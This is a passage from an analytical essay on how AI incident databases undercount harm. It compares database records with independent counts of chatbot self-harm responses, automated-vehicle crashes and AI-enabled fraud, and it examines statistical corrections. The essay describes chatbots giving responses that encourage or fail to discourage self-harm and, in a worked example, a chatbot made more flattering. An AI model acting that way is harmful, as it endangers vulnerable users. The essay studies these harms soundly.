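Agreed answers are useful for testing software, but they hide the original disagreement. If one expert rates an invasion of privacy as minor and another rates it as severe, they may settle on moderate. Anyone who sees only the final rating might assume that both experts considered the case moderate from the start.

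### What happens when researchers drop disputed records

Researchers often have good reasons to keep only the records they are sure about. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* rated tasks from 0 to 3 by how far an incident involved them, and kept only those that scored 3 to ensure accuracy. Mengesha and colleagues counted only full matches when estimating the minimum number of harms, which makes sense because a minimum should exclude doubtful cases.

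If an analyst removes unclear cases, the remaining records no longer represent the original collection. In CSET's early coding, 41 of 100 incidents had definitely caused harm and 44 were unclear. Without the unclear cases, the share with definite harm would rise from 41% to 73% (41 of 56). A chart of the results would make it look as though most incidents in the collection had caused definite harm.

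Disagreement between coders can add to this effect. Suppose a team starts with 200 records, 100 of clear-cut harms and 100 of borderline conduct. Two coders label each record "harm", "no harm" or "unclear". They agree on 95 of the clear-cut records but only 60 of the borderline ones, and both label 30 of those 60 "unclear". If the team removes the records on which the coders disagree and then those both called unclear, 30 of the 100 borderline records remain.

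| Records kept | Clear-cut | Borderline | Clear-cut share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Coders gave the same label | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| The label was not "unclear" | 95 | 30 | 76% |

Borderline conduct has fallen from half of the records to about a quarter, even though both coders worked carefully. If the borderline and clear-cut groups each originally included ten deaths, and the deaths were no easier to classify than the other cases, the team would lose about seven of the borderline deaths and probably no more than one of the clear-cut ones.

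## Incident records compared with independent measurements

Coders can only label cases that have already reached a database. Finding out how many never do requires a count of events that doesn't depend on journalists or editors, and for most kinds of AI harm there isn't one. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to construct one for US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm.

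### Chatbots and self-harm

Estimates from company data put the number of chatbot responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Searches of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found only two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, or one for every 1.2 million such responses in the first year and one for every 333,000 in the second. Searches of AIM found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

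Even the number of matching records is uncertain. In a draft dated April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues reported 17 matches for 2025 in the AIID instead of 12, and 55 in AIM instead of 77 (counting duplicates). These differences are tiny compared with the estimated total, which is in the millions, so the comparison depends almost entirely on that estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues calculated it month by month. The table follows their steps for the first and last months, converted to weekly figures. (The 63% is the share that their totals imply.)

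| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Keep the 18% who are in the US | 25 million | 153 million |
| Divide by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic (75%, then 63%) to include other chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Take the 0.15% who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Take the share who get an undesired response (60%, then 8%) | 31,000 | 29,000 |

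If growth was steady between the two dates, there were about 4 million risky conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which matches their totals. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesired through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. About four fifths of the 4 million undesired responses in 2025 therefore come from the first seven months.

### Testing the estimate

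The assumed shares of undesired responses are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 model released in August complied with the company's standards in 77% of a set of more than 1,000 self-harm conversations, and that the October update did so in 91%. These rates are close to the 80% and 92% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, but OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Applying them to every risky conversation would therefore probably overstate the share of undesired responses.

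Results also vary between tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model produced forbidden content in about 13% of one set of self-harm tests and 20% of another, compared with a 23% failure rate in the larger set. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult too.

The 60% figure matters most because it covers 19 of the 24 months. OpenAI's written results don't include this rate for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before GPT-5, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the company presented some percentages only in charts or as relative changes. Clinicians who rated difficult conversations for OpenAI found that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction. If the 8% is right and the clinicians' 52% applies, GPT-4o's rate would have been about 17%, and the totals would be roughly 700,000 for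 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025. The clinicians and the automated test used different conversations, so these aren't better estimates, but they show how much the totals depend on the 60% assumption.

The rate in everyday use is unknown. OpenAI estimated that its changes had cut undesired responses to real users by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after. If ordinary conversations produced undesired responses a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

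The 0.15% could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI explains that software that detects rare events must allow some false alarms to catch most of the real cases. If 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, software that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 others would give a rate of 0.15%, although the true rate is 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Mengesha and colleagues also applied this October 2025 figure to conversations from as far back as January 2024.

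However, the 0.15% estimate is also biased towards clear cases, because it covers only explicit signs. In a later post, OpenAI acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. A user who talks for weeks about being a burden to his family, but never mentions suicide, might not appear in the company's figure or in an incident database.

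Extending OpenAI's figures to other companies affects the estimate less. For ChatGPT alone, the same method gives about 1.8 million undesired responses in 2024 and 2.8 million in 2025. The extension may still hide important differences between products. Mengesha and colleagues note that character platforms, which are popular with teenagers, are designed to agree with users. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026.

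Even if the true total for 2025 were a thousandth of the estimate, there would have been 4,000 undesired responses, compared with 12 AIID records. Such responses therefore likely greatly outnumber records, even if the estimate contains large errors.

But the two numbers measure different things. The estimate counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, whether or not anyone was harmed, and can count the same person again each week. Under the AIID's rules, most of these responses would count as incidents only if they had further consequences. Much of the gap may therefore reflect what the database is meant to record.

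It is also unclear from the gap which responses are missing. A chatbot that explains how to tie a noose has clearly failed, but it is more debatable whether a sympathetic reply that never suggests calling a helpline is a failure. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so many of the responses they rated were probably borderline. Nobody has checked whether the disputed responses are less likely to lead to an incident record.

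### Crashes that companies must report

A much better count exists for automated vehicles, because US law requires companies to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected the reports since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused certain kinds of injury or damage.

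Companies must report a crash whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it, and nobody has to show that the software caused the crash. A crash can therefore enter this dataset even when its cause is in doubt, whereas such doubt can keep a chatbot case out of the news.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 qualifying crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. In their April draft, they also searched the AIID for vehicles at the same levels of automation and found four matching incidents in each year, or one for every 134 crash reports in 2024 and one for every 255 in 2025. With so few AIID incidents, it could be chance that their number did not rise along with the crash reports.

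The AIID and NHTSA also count differently, because one AIID incident can include many instances of harm. The four AIID incidents from 2024 covered an estimated 15 to 305 instances, and the four from 2025 covered 37. If every instance was a crash that NHTSA also counted, the AIID covered between 3% and 57% of the crashes in 2024 and about 4% in 2025. A company may also file several reports about one crash. Mengesha and colleagues did not match individual crash reports with AIID incidents, so it is unclear which crashes are missing from the AIID.

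From 16 June 2025, partway through the period compared, NHTSA also set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes and usually required only one company to report each crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, gives the example of another vehicle hitting an automated one and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences. Companies had to report that crash under the old rules but not the new ones. The 1,021 reports for 2025 therefore probably understate the increase in crashes. The new threshold excludes minor crashes whether or not their cause is clear.

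Crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed but need an attentive driver, suggest that incidents may go unrecorded when the system's role is unclear. Many of these cars record little about whether the system was on. NHTSA warns that the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that the crash may be missing from the data if the owner doesn't mention the system. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them.

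Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 equally serious crashes with a driver-assistance system on. One manufacturer receives data from every car and reports all 100. The other relies on customers' accounts, only 30 of which mention the system, so it reports 30. The 70 missing crashes are just as serious, but it is harder to establish that the system was on. This is how unclear cases would go missing, and NHTSA describes it happening in its own data, though it does not estimate how many crashes are missing.

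### Investment fraud and unrecognised AI

Fraud provides another comparison. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 AIID incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025 involving investment scams that used deepfakes. The FBI, the US federal police agency, received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which roughly 4,400 mentioned AI. (The FBI had not reported this figure in earlier years.)

Most victims of investment fraud know they have lost money, but may not know that AI was involved. For example, someone who still believes that a deepfake video showed a real billionaire can't report the deepfake to the FBI. About 62,000 of the 73,000 complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If a large share of those scams used AI, most victims either failed to recognise it or didn't mention it. But the FBI does not know how many of the scams used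 AI, so the gap between 4,400 and 62,000 suggests, but does not establish, that AI use is under-reported.

Mengesha and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a consumer organisation), though the surveys date from 2005 to 2017.

| Kind of event in the US, 2025 | AIID matches | Independent count | Events per match |
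|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle crash | 4 | 1,021 company reports | 255 |
| Investment fraud involving AI | 21 | 4,400 complaints mentioning AI | 210 |
| Undesired chatbot response about self-harm | 12 | 4 million, estimated | 333,000 |

On these figures, a crash is about 1,300 times as likely to have a matching record as an undesired chatbot response. This difference may not be an effect of ambiguity, because every crash in the table caused some injury or damage, while an unknown number of the chatbot responses did. If one response in 1,300 led to a harm eligible for the AIID, harmful responses and crashes would be equally likely to appear in it.

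### Harms to workers and children

Two other studies looked at areas where much of the harm may be slow or spread thinly over many people. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined how AIM and the AIID represent harms to workers, focusing on the United States. Using AIM's labels, Ledford found 600 US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and the start of August 2024. The AIID had no equivalent label, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "scheduling", read the matches and kept 57.

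The gap between AIM's 600 worker incidents and Ledford's 57 from AIID is weak evidence of which database misses more. AIM's software marked 35% of its incidents as future threats, whereas Ledford excluded speculative harms and any that did not unambiguously concern the workplace. Without the future threats, AIM would still have about 390 incidents, but the comparison would still be between incidents chosen by software and incidents chosen by a person.

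The study shows that even recorded labour harms can be hard to find. All six incidents that matched a search for "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Ledford found that labour was often a background detail in a news report about something else. For example, an article on cancelled flights might mention in its last paragraph that scheduling software had left cabin crew exhausted. The database would contain evidence of harm to workers, but a researcher searching for labour incidents might miss it.

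Ledford also suspected that AIM overrepresents entertainment, because the Hollywood strikes attracted so much coverage. He had no independent measure of how AI affects workers in different industries, so he could not test this or estimate how many slow harms were missing.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving people under 18: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation (316 incidents), followed by sexual exploitation (131). Jiao and colleagues warn that these numbers reflect what becomes public, and that dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems are probably undercounted. Li and colleagues made a similar argument about gradual harms.

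The study's data can't confirm that incident records underrepresent slow harms, though the argument is sensible. The records do include slow harms, and addiction or compulsive use was the most common psychological harm, with 79 incidents. Even if sexualisation is four times as common in the records as addiction, we would need to know how many children experience each to tell whether the records are biased. A survey of children could provide those numbers, but the study doesn't compare its records with one.

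An empty category does not show that a harm is missing from the incident reports. Jiao and colleagues found no incidents of anxiety or desensitisation, but they gave each incident only one individual harm. If classmates circulate a fake nude of a girl and she becomes too anxious to go to school, the coders would probably record sexualisation. The totals would then omit her anxiety, even if the news reports had described it.

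Coders also judged whether each harm had happened or was only a plausible worst case. In a sample of 150 incidents, they agreed moderately on this (a kappa of 0.58) and somewhat better on the category of harm (0.73 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha). This fits the idea that whether a harm occurred can be harder to settle than what type it was. But, as in other coding studies, the sample contains only cases that databases had accepted.

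### The comparison nobody has made

The figures on crashes and fraud are good evidence that the AIID misses most such events, including many that are easy to confirm. The self-harm estimate suggests that the database contains very few of the cases where chatbots respond badly, though many of those may not meet its inclusion rules. The studies of workers and children do not measure under-recording, because neither includes an independent count of harm.

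None of this evidence directly shows that borderline cases are less likely to be recorded than clear ones of the same severity. NHTSA's warning about driver-assistance crashes comes closest, but it describes a mechanism without measuring its effect. The existing studies weren't designed to detect an effect of ambiguity, so there may still be a large one.

A direct test would start with a list of events that did not come from the news. Reviewers who did not know which events were in a database would rate how severe each event was and, separately, how easy it was to establish what happened, what part AI played and whether anyone was harmed. Researchers could then compare how often clear and unclear events of equal severity appeared in the database.

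A random sample would be inefficient, because at one AIID incident per 255 crash reports, 1,000 reports would yield only about four incidents. Comparing the crashes in a database with unrecorded crashes of similar severity would be easier. If the AI system's part was clear in 80 of 100 recorded crashes but in only 150 of 300 unrecorded ones, the odds that it was clear would be four to one among recorded crashes and one to one among unrecorded ones. Since few crashes enter a database, a crash in which the system's part was clear would then be about four times as likely to be recorded as one in which it was unclear.

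Researchers could begin with NHTSA's public files, but finding 100 recorded crashes would take several years of data and probably AIM's records as well. Some cases would be hard to rate because companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential.

Researchers can use crash records to test whether incident databases miss cases where the AI system's role is unclear, but these records are less useful for cases where it is unclear whether anything harmful happened. To study those cases, researchers would need complaints from chatbot users, including complaints that never reached a journalist. Clinicians could rate the severity and clarity of each complaint before anyone searched the databases for it. Only the chatbot companies have those complaints and the conversations behind them.

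## What incident counts can show about rates

Until companies release that kind of data, people who want to know how often AI systems cause harm will keep using incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people, most of them working on AI risk, and 40 rated the need for better ways to track how different types of incident are changing at four or five out of five.

People can also give incident counts more authority than they deserve. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A post on the AI Incident Database (AIID) blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian called this informal post a study in the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's executive director, warn that incident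 databases can't measure risk without further data on how widely people use AI systems and how often incidents are recorded. The AIID's editorial guide gives a similar warning.

### From events to records

For any one type of event, the number of records to expect depends on three quantities:

expected records = exposure × base rate × inclusion probability

Exposure multiplied by the base rate gives the number of events, and the inclusion probability is the share that the database records.

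Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot in a year. One conversation in 10,000 leads to a clear-cut harm, such as a hospital stay after the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. One in 100 involves borderline conduct, such as encouraging a risky investment that some financial advisers would defend. A database records a fifth of the clear-cut harms but only one in 5,000 of the borderline events.

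| | Clear-cut | Borderline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | |
| Events | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.2 | 0.0002 | |
| Expected records | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Clear-cut harms make up 91% of the records but 1% of the events. The inclusion probabilities behind these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the database recorded one borderline event in 50, it would have 200 borderline records, and clear-cut harms would make up 9% of all records. They would still be overrepresented, but readers could at least see that borderline conduct was more common.

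Incident records alone are not enough to work out how many events occurred. Two borderline records could come from 10,000 events that each had a 0.0002 probability of being included, or from ten events that each had a 0.2 probability.

### When the bias cancels out of a trend

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out when researchers compare them. For a single type of event, the algebra supports them. If *N* is the number of events and *q* the inclusion probability, then

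records in year 2 / records in year 1 = (*N*₂ × *q*) / (*N*₁ × *q*) = *N*₂ / *N*₁

If clear-cut harms double from 100 to 200, the expected records double from 20 to 40. The researcher doesn't need to know *q* to see this trend, provided *q* stays the same. The combined total also shows the right trend if both types of event grow at the same pace. If both double, the expected total rises from 22 to 44.

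The method fails when the mix of events changes. Suppose the company halves the number of clear-cut failures in the second year, but also makes the chatbot more flattering, which doubles the number of borderline events. The expected number of records is now 10 for clear-cut events and 4 for borderline ones. Total records have fallen from 22 to 14, even though total events have risen from 10,100 to 20,050. The inclusion probability of each type is unchanged, but the share of all events that become records has fallen from 0.22% to 0.07%, because a larger proportion of events are borderline and the database usually misses those.

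Such a change is plausible, because companies have the strongest reasons to fix the failures that get into the news.

An analyst could avoid the error by counting the two types separately, since the clear-cut records correctly halve and the borderline ones correctly double. However, this requires enough records, each labelled by how clear the case was. With an expected two borderline records in the first year and four in the second, there is about a 27% chance that the second year's count will be no higher than the first's, even though the events have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues programmed their search software not to report a trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. Their own search of the AIID for chatbots and self-harm found only two for 2024, which is below that minimum.

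The inclusion probability can also change with press attention. If reporters became twice as likely to cover chatbots that flatter users, the number of borderline records would rise from two to four even if the chatbots behaved the same.

### Zero records and lower bounds

A database may contain no borderline records for a year even if thousands of borderline events occurred. If each of *N* events has the same independent chance *q* of being recorded, the chance that none is recorded is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which falls to about 5% when *N* reaches 3/*q*. With *q* at 0.0002, an empty category is therefore compatible, at that 5% threshold, with up to about 15,000 borderline events. The 10,000 events in the example would leave no records about 14% of the time.

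An absence of clear-cut records is much more informative. With an inclusion probability of 0.2, more than about 13 events would probably produce at least one record. But both calculations depend on knowing *q*. If the database recorded one borderline event in 50,000 instead of one in 5,000, zero records would be compatible with 150,000 events.

Incident records can give a lower bound on the number of events if each record describes a separate event that really happened and fits the definition in use. For example, 22 such records mean that at least 22 events took place. Unproven allegations, duplicates and composite narratives can all break these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported. That may well be true, but it relies on a judgement about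 how much is missing rather than on the records themselves.

The search for chatbots and self-harm shows how easily a lower bound can be wrong. Nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases attributed to the AIID matches for 2025 came from two composite narratives. One was about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide, and the other was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OpenAI statement concerns people who might receive a harmful response, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. The six AIID records about individual people are a much safer lower bound.

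The 21 AIID matches for investment scams using deepfakes in 2025 gave a range of 23 to 970,166 victims, and only the low end of such a range can serve as a lower bound.

A change in the lower bound is also weak evidence about the trend. In the invented example, the lower bound falls from 22 to 14 while the number of events nearly doubles. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem with wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The AIID had six matching incidents for 2022 and six for 2024, but the estimated number of arrests they covered rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each of those years. Because there was no reliable estimate of the total, the researchers declined to say whether wrongful arrests were increasing.

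### Dividing by exposure

Dividing counts by exposure can show whether a rise in harm only reflects more use, but it doesn't correct for a changing mix of events. Suppose conversations also doubled to two million in the year records fell from 22 to 14. Records per million conversations would fall from 22 to 7, which looks like a large improvement, but events per million would barely change, from 10,100 to 10,025.

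The trajectory method of Mengesha and colleagues uses independent estimates of harm where possible, and incident records mainly as a lower bound. Researchers estimate harm and exposure in two periods and compare how fast each has grown. They call the trajectory "mitigating" if exposure rises and harm per unit of exposure falls, "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if exposure falls and harm per unit rises, and "receding" if both fall. They are supposed to abstain when the evidence is too weak.

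The method gave the same classification to the estimates for self-harm conversations and the crash reports for automated vehicles.

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million undesired responses (1.7 times) | 537 to 1,021 crash reports (1.9 times) |
| Exposure, 2024 to 2025 | 4 million to 12 million conversations (3 times) | 57 million to 187 million miles (3.3 times) |
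| Harm per unit of exposure | 60% to 33% | 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles |
| Classification | Mitigating | Mitigating |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling. On these estimates, chatbots gave 1.6 million more undesired responses in 2025 than in 2024.

The self-harm result also adds little to the assumptions behind it. The 60% and 33% are averages of the shares of undesired responses that Mengesha and colleagues assumed, so the fall from 60% to 33% was not derived from incident records or complaints.

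If the share of weekly users at risk were 0.10% throughout, rather than the assumed 0.15%, all the totals would be a third lower but the trends would be the same. An error in the assumed 60% share of undesired responses would change the trends, because that figure applies to all of 2024 but only seven months of 2025. If the older model's share was 17%, as the ratings by OpenAI's clinicians might suggest, harm rose about 2.5 times and harm per conversation fell by about a sixth, rather than by more than 40%.

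The vehicle result is stronger because companies have to report crashes, but its mileage figure is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues estimated 2025 mileage by scaling up the figure announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry. One was its 49% share of miles. The other was its 68% share of crash reports, which is a good guide to mileage only if Waymo's cars crash as often as its competitors' do. Using 49% alone would give roughly 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and 68% alone about 7.5. Both are below the 9.4 for 2024, so the improvement doesn't depend on this choice. Some of the improvement may still come from the looser reporting rules of June 2025.

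Mengesha and colleagues give each total an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. Software then draws thousands of possible values and counts how often each classification results. For self-harm, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. For vehicles, "mitigating" received 91%. These percentages are less precise than they look because the researchers chose the uncertainty factors by judgement. The software also draws harm and exposure independently, although in the self-harm case the researchers had calculated one from the other.

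Exposure is hardest to measure when people misuse AI deliberately, because attackers don't report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to track AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies using Verizon's annual reports. Recorded breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But in most cases Verizon did not know the company's size, and nobody knew how many attacks had taken place, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the trend.

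One possible measure of exposure to deepfake investment scams is the number of American adults who use the internet, roughly 249 million. But that number hardly changes from year to year and doesn't measure how many scams each person sees.

### Correcting for delays and publicity

Public health agencies also have to judge how a disease is spreading from incomplete reports. Abraham and colleagues applied some of these agencies' techniques to AIID records of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles and 296 involving deepfakes. They adjusted for exposure, reporting delays and publicity, then assigned each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic", as a health agency might for an epidemic.

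The correction for delays uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If a database normally receives half of its reports about an event within a month, and it has ten records of last month's events, about ten more are probably still to come. Of the deepfake incidents that the AIID has recorded since 2021, 97.7% surfaced within four months. The correction is useful for recent months, which otherwise appear to have had fewer events than they did. But it adds only events that somebody will eventually report. In the chatbot example, it could raise an incomplete count to 22 but couldn't recover the other 10,078 events.

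To measure exposure to deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the stars that people give to software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved the value of each star every two years. Stars are a reasonable sign of interest but a weaker measure of use, because people may star a tool they never use or make many fake videos without starring anything.

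The correction for publicity relies on Google searches for the word "deepfake". In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but this result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121). Even a more certain result would be hard to interpret, because real harm also makes people search. If fake nudes spread through dozens of schools in the same month, searches and incident records would both rise, and attributing the extra records to publicity would remove part of a real increase.

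Abraham and colleagues could check their vehicle results because California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts of AIID incidents and reported collisions had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.199. The model assigned the same phase from both sources in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.062).

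Some of this mismatch is unsurprising. The AIID never had more than four such incidents in a month, and with numbers so small, chance alone would weaken the correlation. The AIID also covers crashes outside California. But one episode is harder to explain this way. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Average incident levels for autonomous vehicles in the AIID rose over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the AIID alone gave no sign that a large source of collisions had disappeared.

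The same comparison shows that a rate calculated directly from news-based records can mislead. Dividing 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, which looks slightly better than the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Abraham and colleagues advise caution, partly because the mileage covers only California while the incidents come from several places. Mandatory company reports to the federal regulator, which include minor crashes, imply a rate of 9.4 per million miles in 2024, so the choice of numerator can greatly change how safe robotaxis appear.

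Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model is inadequate on its own and that experts should use it as one source among several. They show how this might work by reading the AIID's vehicle reports and identifying when Cruise expanded in California and when it withdrew. The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't blind, because they had already analysed the California data in the same paper.

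Deepfake incidents have no official count to compare against. The model places the start of a lasting increase in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The 43 months that followed count as "endemic and mitigated" under the original six-phase rules, but as "endemic and unmitigated" under a simpler set. Abraham and colleagues prefer the second label because nobody has shown that an intervention reduced the risk, which is a sensible reason but comes from outside the model.

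### Attention and growing under-reporting

A rate calculated from incident records can also fall because people report fewer of the incidents. This could affect an index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI systems whose lead author works at an AI underwriting company. The index combines AIID incidents, lawsuits over generative AI, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about harmful content and banned accounts, and compares them with measures of usage, such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on AI models.

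From 2023 to 2025, incidents on this index grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by more than 80%. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable, but call the conclusion "directional but not definitive".

Trout and colleagues identify two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database's counts over time. Growing attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity with it leaves more incidents unreported. They suspect that under-reporting "heavily dominates", but they don't measure either effect.

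In the chatbot example, suppose clear-cut harms doubled from 100 one year to 200 the next. Greater attention might raise the inclusion probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and growing familiarity might then cut it to 0.1. The database would have 20 records in both years, even though harms had doubled.

If Trout and colleagues are right about under-reporting, the case for improvement they draw from their index is weaker. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level. If the share of incidents that reached these sources fell by the same proportion, the true rate did not change. Such a large drop in reporting over two years may be unlikely, but the index can't rule it out.

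The researchers tested the index by leaving out one or two of its components at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. This makes it unlikely that a single odd series caused the result, but it is weaker evidence against a bias that several series share, such as declining interest in familiar failures. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation cases per message fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations.

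### Bounds that allow for missing cases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend another approach for the AIID because the database tends to capture highly visible events. They suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which consider the most extreme possibilities for the missing cases and give a range for the true answer instead of a single estimate. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

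To apply the idea to the chatbot example, let *p* be the share of records that are clear-cut and *u* the share of events that went unrecorded. At one extreme, all the missing events are borderline. At the other, they are all clear-cut. The true share of clear-cut events must then lie between

(1 − *u*) × *p* and (1 − *u*) × *p* + *u*

If half of the events were missing, so that the 22 records came from 44 events, between 45% and 95% of events would be clear-cut. If the 22 records came from 10,100 events, the range would be 0.2% to 99.98%, which includes the true share of 1% but also almost every other possible share. A researcher also needs to know *u*, and therefore the total number of events, which is usually unknown.

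The range narrows if we assume that clear-cut events are at least as likely as borderline ones to become records. The clear-cut share of events then can't be higher than the clear-cut share of records, which is 91%, so it could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 91%.

Srivastava and Sah want to use incident data to find out whether more automation leads to more harm, but ambiguity could seriously distort the answer. Suppose one bank lets software reject loan applications by itself, and another has a clerk approve each recommendation. Both wrongly reject 1,000 people. At the first bank, the software's part is obvious, so 20 cases become records. At the second, people can argue over whether the clerk or the software was to blame, and only two cases are recorded. Full automation would look ten times as harmful although it caused the same number of wrong decisions. Srivastava and Sah leave collecting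 and analyzing real data to future work, so they don't show how wide the bounds would be in practice.

### Estimating the total from two databases

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by capturing some animals, marking and releasing them, and later capturing a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first capture probably included about half of the population. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from two incomplete lists. With *A* cases on one list, *B* on the other and *M* on both,

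estimated total = *A* × *B* / *M*

This method can greatly undercount events when incident databases share a bias toward clear-cut harms. Suppose two databases cover the chatbot in the example, with the same inclusion probabilities, and choose their cases independently. Each has 22 records. Of the 100 clear-cut harms, about four will be in both (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). Of the 10,000 borderline events, practically none will be (10,000 × 0.0002 × 0.0002, or 0.0004). The formula gives 22 × 22 / 4, or 121 events, but there were 10,100.

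The estimate is so low because the formula assumes that every event is equally likely to become a record. Both databases favour the same newsworthy cases, so their overlap makes them look far more complete than they are. For clear-cut harms alone, the method gives the correct total, 20 × 20 / 4 = 100. For borderline events alone, it would also work on average, but the two databases would share a borderline record only about once in 2,500 years, and without a shared record the formula divides by zero.

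Real databases are not independent either. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Suppose newspapers report 25 of the 100 clear-cut harms, and each database picks up 80% of what newspapers report. Each database would still have 20 clear-cut records, but they would now share 16. The formula would give 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, which is the number of clear-cut harms that newspapers reported and leaves out the other 75.

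Small numbers also make the estimates unstable. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID records and three AIM records about individuals harmed in connection with chatbots and self-harm. The estimated total would be 18 if the two databases had one of these cases in common, nine if they had two, and six if they had three. A single mistake in matching records could therefore halve or double the estimate.

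### Testing a detector on recorded incidents

Biased records can also mislead people who use them to test safety tools. Medicine has a similar problem, called spectrum bias: a diagnostic test may seem very accurate on patients with advanced disease but perform much worse on patients with early or mild symptoms.

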